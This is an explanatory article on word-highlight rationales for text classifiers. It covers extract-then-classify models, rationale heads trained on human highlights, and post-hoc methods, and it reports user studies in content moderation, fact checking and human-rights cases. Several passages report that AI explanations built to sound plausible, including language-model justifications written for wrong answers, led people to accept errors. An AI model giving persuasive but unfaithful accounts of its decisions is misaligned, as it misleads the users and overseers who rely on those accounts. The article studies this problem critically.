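An extract-then-classify model makes most sense when a person will check each label against the marked words, as in medical coding, because the person and the classifier then have the same evidence. It works best on tasks where a short passage is enough to determine the label. Training the selector on human highlights and the classifier separately avoids most of the instability, but the team should expect some loss of accuracy and check whether the selector is encoding the label in its choice of words. This design does not stop a classifier from using a patient's name or gender, because the selector can still read both. The team has to remove them before the text reaches the selector.

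The losses in *UNIREX* are better suited to training a classifier to decide for the reasons people give, provided the team has at least a few dozen highlighted texts. Brinner and Zarrieß's approach is better suited to finding out what a classifier relies on, including shortcuts such as "waiter". Adding a token loss on human highlights to their masks would defeat this purpose by training the masks to leave "waiter" out. A team that wants both kinds of rationale can train a separate head on the highlights and flag texts where the two rationales differ.

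If the classifier is already in use and its labels must not change, the team can run a post-hoc method on the training texts and train a separate network to predict the resulting word scores. In Brinner and Zarrieß's film review tests, such a network scored higher than the slow post-hoc method it had learned from, both on agreement with annotators (an AUPRC of 0.565 versus 0.428) and on the removal test (a comprehensiveness of 0.652 versus 0.478).

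## What the marked words tell the people who use them

The marked words in the restaurant review can help a reader judge whether the review is negative, or understand why the classifier labeled it negative. Pruthi and colleagues distinguish these two uses as evidence and explanation.

Whether a passage is evidence for a label depends on the task, and any competent reader can judge it, so human highlights can serve as the answer key. An explanation describes how one particular model chose the label, and no answer key exists for that. If a team replaced the restaurant classifier with another that gave the same labels, the evidence would be as good as before, but the explanation might no longer be true.

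### The case for each use

The best argument for marking the evidence is that the reader doesn't have to trust the model. In a long clinical note, one sentence may be enough to confirm a diagnosis, and a doctor who has read that sentence doesn't need to know how the software found it.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of checking. Participants judged AI-generated answers about science news articles. The researchers had deliberately made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group had the full article, another had three paragraphs from it, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. The researchers selected the paragraphs with a standard search formula that matched words in the answer, so the paragraphs contained no information about how the AI had reached it. People with the paragraphs still judged the answers about as accurately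 as people with the full article, and faster.

The written explanations also saved time, but people who read them missed more of the wrong answers. The researchers had prompted the language model to justify every answer it received, although its output sometimes contradicted the wrong ones. The result therefore mainly shows the risk of one-sided explanations. For complex answers, Irons and colleagues think reading the full article may be safer than using either kind of help.

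One argument for explanation is that evidence concerns only the text at hand. A hospital that wants to know whether a classifier will work on another ward's notes has to know what its labels depend on. Another is that evidence helps only when the reader can confirm the label from the text. No sentence in a discharge note proves that the patient will die within 30 days, so a doctor who doubts that prediction can't verify it by reading the marked words.

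Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, also object on ethical grounds. Users want to understand a system's decision, but a system built to give plausible explanations is designed to persuade them.

A head trained on human highlights is suited to marking evidence for a label. Showing those marks under a heading such as "Why we flagged this post" implies that they explain the classifier's decision, and the training doesn't support that claim.

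### Moderators, affected users, developers and auditors

A moderator can use the marks to decide where to look first. If the marked word "ignored" really is a complaint in its sentence, the label has some support. The likely mistake is assuming that unmarked text is harmless. A participant in the study of *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a tool that highlights fallacies on web pages, worried about this. The study suggests encouraging people to read the text first and showing the highlights after a delay. This loses some of the time the highlights save, so it probably suits appeals better than a queue of thousands of posts.

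Someone whose post a platform has removed can learn from the marks which words annotators tend to find offensive, but not whether changing those words would save the post. In the restaurant example, a customer who rewrites "cold" and "ignored" but keeps "waiter" may get the same label. The marks can also be a poor basis for an appeal. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a long product review in which a model marks only the word "nice". A user who wants to argue about the role of sturdiness can't tell from that mark whether it affected the label.

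Developers want to know whether the classifier used the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones, because each fault needs a different repair. They can't find this out from a parallel head's marks. Sensible marks beside a wrong label suggest that the classifier misinterpreted a marked word such as "cold", when it may have used an unmarked one such as "easy". Marks that make no sense show that the rationale head needs work, but the classifier may be fine.

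An auditor who wants to check whether a moderation system penalises posts for mentioning a religion has to swap the religious words and compare the labels. Counting how often the head marks those words mostly measures the annotators' habits. If the annotators were told to mark only insults, the head would rarely mark "Muslim" even if the classifier relied on that word. The marks can show the auditor what the annotators treated as offensive.

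### A wrong label with a sensible highlight

Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model wrongly labels it negative and marks "disappointed". But the word "Iran" decided the label, as it was common in negative reviews in the training data. Changing it to "Hawaii" makes the label positive.

In one example, the selector of an extract-then-classify model reacts to "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the classifier, because annotators avoid justifying a label with a country's name. A parallel head could easily produce the same result.

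Highlighting "disappointed" makes the classifier's bias against "Iran" look like a simple misreading. A hurried moderator may accept the label, since "disappointed" is a negative word. A careful one will read the whole sentence, see that it is mostly praise, and correct the label, but will have no reason to suspect "Iran". A developer may add reviews containing "not disappointed" to the training data, which leaves the bias in place. Good evidence can therefore help people fix individual labels without revealing the cause of the errors.

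Experiments confirm that wrong answers are harder to catch when the support for them looks reasonable. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models tag facts in a question and the matching facts in their answer, and showed the tagged facts in colour. They asked 63 students to judge ten answers each, from a pool in which half were wrong, with at most two minutes per answer.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
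|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers that students accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that students rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the model is right. Let a be the share of correct answers. Highlights raise the students' overall accuracy if

84.5a + 54.8(1 − a) > 78.8a + 72.2(1 − a),

which means if a is above about 75%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the students' accuracy would rise from about 78% to 82%. But the share of all answers that are wrong and still get through would also rise, from 2.8% to 4.5%. A team that measured only overall accuracy would count this as an improvement. The calculation is rough, because results varied widely between students and they might behave differently with a more accurate model.

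Written explanations can mislead people even more. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) studied people checking factual claims with help from ChatGPT. On claims where ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, they were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for the baseline group and 54% for people shown retrieved passages instead. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they apparently didn't notice a difference.

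### Experiments with moderation

*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) tested highlights on 480 crowd workers. Each worker read 48 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and guessed how many other people would call each comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. Each of six groups of 80 workers saw a different combination of highlights and a model's prediction.

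| Shown with the comment | Correct | Rated too low | Rated too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and highlighted keywords | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

The paper calls the two kinds of error false negatives and false positives. Their percentages and the accuracy add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all answers.

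None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. But people who saw highlights without a prediction were more lenient, apparently because they concentrated on the marked text and neglected the rest. When a prediction was also shown, highlights made people more willing to reject a "toxic" label and to accept a "not toxic" label, which came with little or no highlighting. The clear benefit of highlights was speed, since they removed the 1.7 seconds that reading a prediction added to each comment.

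These highlights came from an extract-then-classify model, which guarantees that the classifier read only the highlighted words. That guarantee didn't help people spot the model's mistakes. Keywords from a much simpler model, which marked the same words regardless of context, worked about as well.

Carton and colleagues deliberately made the sample difficult by including many comments that the model had misjudged. The model was right on only 37.5% of the sample, compared with 86% of ordinary comments, so the experiment is weak evidence about routine moderation. It also barely tests the claim in *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018), by the same three researchers, that moderators need complete highlights because minimal ones give incomplete information. A sixth group saw only the most toxic passage in each comment and did no worse, but about half of the comments had little or nothing to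 mark in either the complete or the minimal version.

Professional moderators benefited more from a more detailed kind of highlight. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 moderators from Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts. They saw only the text for a third of the posts, the text and the rule it might break for another third, and tagged passages for the rest. In a post comparing immigrants to parasites, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and the remaining words as a dehumanising comparison.

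Tagged passages cut the average decision time by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%. Showing the rule made no difference. Accuracy didn't change significantly, even on posts with wrong explanations. Of the moderators, 36% became significantly faster and 12% slower. All of the slower ones had seen the tagged posts first, so they may still have been getting used to posts unlike those in their normal work.

A rationale head would probably save less time than the tags Calabrese and colleagues tested, because its marks don't identify the target or the kind of abuse. Those tags were human annotations with some deliberate errors added, which left 80% of the explanations correct. The best model then available for producing such tags had an F1 of about 53%, and the researchers feared that explanations so often wrong would hide the value of good ones. Their choice was reasonable for their purpose, but it means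 the experiment shows the benefit of good tags rather than of the tags a current system would produce.

Nguyen and colleagues cite *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019), which found that good highlights reduced the time and effort of classifying texts, while bad ones made people less accurate. A trial should also compare a person using the model with the model alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) lists studies in which explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI alone would have done better still.

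### Ten human-rights cases

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, asked whether extracted passages would convince a lawyer. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and it reached an F1 of 0.77. They then extracted passages with two post-hoc methods. MaRC, an earlier method by Brinner and Zarrieß, searches for a mask that keeps the words supporting the predicted label. ISR tries several ways of scoring words and several passage lengths on each text, then keeps the combination that changes the prediction most.

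A legal expert judged whether the passages from ten cases in which the Court had found a violation supported that outcome, and whether they were enough to reach it. ISR's passages failed both tests in nine cases and MaRC's in seven. Many were broken snippets such as "stated that, based", or strings of dates and paragraph numbers.

MaRC did well on the automatic tests of faithfulness, so a passage can affect a classifier's decision and still be useless to a lawyer. Its normalised comprehensiveness was 0.78 and its normalised sufficiency was 0.61, compared with 0.45 and 0.25 for random words. ISR scored 0.62 and 0.28, so its sufficiency was hardly better than random.

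The test was strict because the expert saw only the extracted passages. A fragment like "Stated that, based" might make sense when highlighted inside its sentence. A single expert judged only ten cases, all of them violations, and the researchers could not afford a larger sample. The results also don't show whether the classifier relied on fragments or whether the two methods cut the text badly.

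A second expert chose passages from the same cases by hand, usually whole paragraphs or long parts of them, and the first expert found these far more sufficient. A rationale head trained on such passages would probably mark text that lawyers could read. But the classifier beside it might still depend on dates and paragraph numbers, and the readable passages would make that harder to notice.

Namazov and colleagues also tried three language models as cheaper evaluators. The model that agreed best with the expert lawyer reached a kappa of 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71, so these models can't yet replace the lawyer.

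### What a list of words leaves out

Even perfectly faithful marks don't show how the marked words combine. If the classifier marks "not cold", the reader still has to work out that "not" reverses "cold".

Marks are harder to interpret when the related words are farther apart. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. The match supports the label, but marking each name separately doesn't show the match. Sun also discusses explanations that score pairs of words or passages. These preserve more information, but a 100-word text has 4,950 possible word pairs, too many to show without selecting among them again.

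Some labels depend on what a text doesn't contain. If a discharge note never mentions a fever, that may count against an infection, but there are no words to mark for it. A blank rationale is also ambiguous. The model may have identified no words that support the label, its cut-off for marking words may be too high, or the relevant passage may have come after the 512th token, where its input was cut off. An interface can at least warn the reader when the model has processed only part of the text.

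A sarcastic text means something different from what its words say. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied SHAP to comments that a classifier had mislabeled, and on some harmless ones SHAP gave most of the credit for the label to a single swear word or political term. One false alarm was a sarcastic remark that Hillary Clinton enjoys looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". Marking a few of those words can't show whether the writer was being abusive, joking or complaining about someone else's insult.

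Hate speech can also be implicit, with no offensive word. In *BiasX* (2023), Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave people written statements of the stereotype that a post implied. On difficult toxic posts, statements written by experts improved performance by 7.2%, and statements written by GPT-3.5 improved it by 2.4%. Written statements can express implications that marked words can't, but given the results on wrong explanations, a team should test the statements on posts with mistaken labels before showing them to moderators.

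A highlight also covers only one text, so it can't show a general rule, such as that "waiter" makes any review look negative. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022) tested whether people could learn such rules. Participants edited texts to make a classifier less confident, with highlights available during practice but not in the final test. For a BERT classifier, the paper reports that popular kinds of highlight didn't help more than giving no explanation. Participants did much better with the word weights of a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT. A builder could give developers and auditors a list of such weights alongside the marks, with a note on how often the linear model's labels match the classifier's.

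### Wording that a developer can defend

Saying that a classifier chose a label because of the marked words requires more evidence than most teams have. The table gives wording for documentation or an interface, starting with the claims that need the least evidence about the classifier.

| What the team has established | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| It trained the head on human highlights | "We trained the system to mark words like those our annotators marked." |
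| The marks agree well with highlights on unseen texts | "The marked words resemble those annotators mark in similar texts." |
| Moderators took part in a trial that included wrong labels | "In our trial, moderators worked faster with the marks and caught as many errors." |
| Removing the marked words lowers the label's probability much more than removing other words | "On average, the marked words affect the classifier's confidence more than other words do." |
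| For each text, the classifier repeats its label when it reads only the marked words | "The marked words alone lead the classifier to the same label." |
| Ordinary edits to marked words usually change the label, and harmless edits to other words rarely do | "In our tests on restaurant reviews, the label depended mainly on the marked words." |

A very high F1 doesn't justify moving down the table. *UNIREX* compares methods trained on human highlights, and the version trained only to match them scored highest on plausibility and lowest on faithfulness, averaged over five datasets. Success with moderators doesn't justify it either. Sun treats usefulness to the reader as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness, and the search formula in Irons and colleagues' study produced useful passages without access to the model's reasons.

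The fifth row uses what Jacovi and Goldberg call predict-select-verify. The classifier labels the full text, a selector picks words that support that label, and the system checks that the classifier gives the same label to those words alone. The check takes one more run per text and is easy to add to a rationale head, which can hide any marks that fail. But passing shows only that the marked words are sufficient for the label, so the classifier may still have relied on other words in the full text.

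An extract-then-classify model supports a different statement: "The classifier received only the marked words, which another component chose from the full text." Without the second half, readers will wrongly assume that the unmarked words had no influence.

None of these tests shows that the marks include everything that influenced the label. Jacovi and Goldberg say that people who see the marks could reasonably assume they do, so the documentation should explicitly warn against this assumption. A sentence such as "Other words may also have affected this label" is short enough to appear beside the marks.

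When a moderator removes a post, the notice to the person who wrote it should give the moderator's reasons. It can cite the marked words if the moderator agrees that they break a rule. If the system removed the post without review, and the team has tested only whether the marked words match those that annotators mark, the notice can say that the post contains words annotators often mark as abusive, but it should not say that the system removed the post because of them.
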